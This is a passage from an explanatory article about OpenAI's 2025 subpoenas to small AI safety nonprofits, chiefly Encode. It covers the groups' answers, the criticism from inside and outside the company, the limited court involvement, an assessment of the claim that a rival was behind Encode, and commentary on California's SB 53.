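OpenAI also had an interest in the bill. Kwon said the company had not opposed it, and the committee's summary did not list OpenAI among the opponents. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) reports Calvin's claim that OpenAI had nonetheless tried to weaken the bill. In a letter to Newsom, the company had asked the state to treat developers as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined an international framework such as the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI had already signed the European code, so it could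 have qualified for that exemption.

### Why OpenAI wanted the funders' names

Kwon said it was odd for an AI safety group to side with Musk, and that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding. OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a "commercial competitive interest" in harming OpenAI. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for the company, described the issue as one of conflicts of interest and said OpenAI wanted transparency about the groups' funders and whether they held direct stakes in its competitors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

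Kwon was right that Encode had not published a complete list of donors with amounts. But opposing OpenAI's restructuring was weak evidence of a link to Musk. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, called Kwon's argument ridiculous because most people in AI safety were skeptical of the restructuring. Encode had also been campaigning on AI for more than four years before Musk's bid for OpenAI.

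OpenAI's evidence against another group was weaker still. The Decoder reported that OpenAI suspected a connection between Musk and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity because the group's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place. The elderly couple who owned the house said they had named the company after the street, formerly called Tesla Street.

### Encode's answer and the reaction inside OpenAI

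Encode refused to hand over any documents. Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode, had never spoken to its staff and was not behind SB 53. Encode's founder, Revanur, called any suggestion of hidden motives "false and a distraction". Encode's lawyers sent OpenAI a formal objection, and Calvin said the company never replied. Kwon said that Encode's counsel had denied having some of the material and refused to answer other requests.

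Encode had three full-time employees, while investors valued OpenAI at about half a trillion dollars. A small group has to pay lawyers even to refuse a subpoena, so OpenAI could impose a cost on its critics even if it obtained no documents. Calvin called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life.

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticized the company on X, writing that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so. He accepted that Musk was "out to get us" but thought OpenAI could fight him using public information. He warned the company against becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". Helen Toner, who had left OpenAI's board after its failed attempt to remove Altman in 2023, praised some of the company's safety work but accused its policy staff of dishonesty and intimidation.

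Michael Page, a former litigator who had also worked at OpenAI, made the most detailed legal criticism. He said that nonprofits often file amicus briefs and that subpoenaing them for doing so was highly unusual. According to Page, Encode had already disclosed in its brief who funded its work on the case. He agreed that OpenAI had a right to evidence of Musk's alleged harassment, but only through well-founded and narrow requests. Page had himself opposed the restructuring and had worked with several of the subpoenaed groups on a letter against it.

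Page also knew of three other subpoenaed nonprofits: the Midas Project, Eko and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. None had filed an amicus brief in Musk's case, but all had campaigned against the restructuring, as Encode had. OpenAI asked one of them about SB 1047. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said he would have answered "man I wish" if OpenAI had only asked whether Musk funded him.

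The other two sponsors of SB 53 were not among the groups Page listed. If OpenAI had mainly wanted to disrupt the bill, it would probably have pursued them too. The pattern better fits a campaign against critics of the restructuring, although OpenAI also asked Encode about SB 53. Timothy Lee, a journalist who had covered such cases for 20 years, said he had never heard of a company behaving this way. He also suggested that OpenAI may simply have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. Kwon defended the subpoenas as routine rather than blaming the lawyers.

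### What the court did

No judge seems to have ruled on whether Encode had to comply. Calvin said OpenAI did not respond to the objection, and by October Kwon was saying the period for gathering evidence had closed. OpenAI apparently did not pursue the matter.

On August 29 a magistrate judge in the case blocked OpenAI from demanding further evidence about Musk's $97.4 billion offer for the company and any part Meta had played in it, ruling that those subjects had to wait (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). Some of OpenAI's requests to Calvin covered the same subjects. Calvin cited the judge's criticism of OpenAI's conduct to support his complaint, but the ruling was about timing and did not address Encode's subpoena.

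### A rival's hidden hand

The 2024 charges concerned a founder's financial stake and funding from a movement. OpenAI instead suspected that Encode was serving a commercial rival while claiming to speak for the public.

This charge is more serious than either of the earlier ones, because if it were true, Encode would be deceiving legislators about whose interests it represented. It is also easier to test, because it can be true only if a rival paid Encode or influenced what it did.

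Encode's closest known link to Musk is the Future of Life Institute, which has funded Encode and had earlier received money from him. OpenAI named the institute in two of its requests. But most of the institute's wealth came from a 2021 gift of cryptocurrency by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, so Musk's old donations are poor evidence that he was paying Encode, let alone directing it.

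O'Leary's question about stakes in competitors is more relevant to Tallinn than to Musk. Tallinn is Encode's largest known individual donor, and in 2021 he led an early investment round in Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI and supported SB 53. Encode's donation policy does not exclude investors in AI companies, so Encode should expect questions about his investment. The investment does not show that he or Anthropic told Encode what to do, and Anthropic also has to obey SB 53.

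A rival would also have had more to gain from Encode's campaign against the restructuring than from SB 53. Stopping the restructuring would have hurt only OpenAI, while SB 53 applies to every developer that meets its thresholds, including Musk's xAI. OpenAI's suspicion was therefore least plausible when applied to the bill, as it was in the seventh request.

When Kwon defended the subpoenas in October 2025, OpenAI had produced no evidence that a rival was directing Encode. The lawsuit went to trial in Oakland the following spring, and Bloomberg Government's *Musk v. OpenAI Leaves Both Sides Bruised* (2026) described damage to both sides' reputations. The trial exhibits are a natural place to look for evidence of a payment or instruction to Encode, since OpenAI had strong reason to present any it had.

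Also in October 2025, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain regulations that would hurt startups. He was reviving the regulatory-capture theory of 2024. His charge was about Anthropic's open lobbying, so it did not depend on a claim that the sponsors were secretly paid.

### Ball on SB 53

Ball had spent part of 2025 working on AI policy in the White House. In a blog post that August, he praised SB 53's drafters for respecting technical reality and showing some restraint. The bill resembled the smaller measures he had suggested after the veto of SB 1047.

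Ball's tone changed even though the people behind the bill had changed little. Wiener was still the author, two of the sponsors had returned, and the head of the third came from CAIS and Open Philanthropy. Ball could approve of their restraint and still stand by his account of how the movement had gained influence in Sacramento, but he evidently cared more about what the new bill contained than about who was behind it.

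At least one sponsor wanted to go further than SB 53. When Secure AI Project endorsed Tom Steyer, Beckstead praised his commitment to mandatory safety testing before release and mandatory minimum standards, according to Steyer's campaign. Those policies go well beyond SB 53 and are closer to the bill Newsom vetoed. Opponents who had warned that the sponsors would ask for more after a modest first law could cite the endorsement as evidence, though Secure AI Project had made its aims public.
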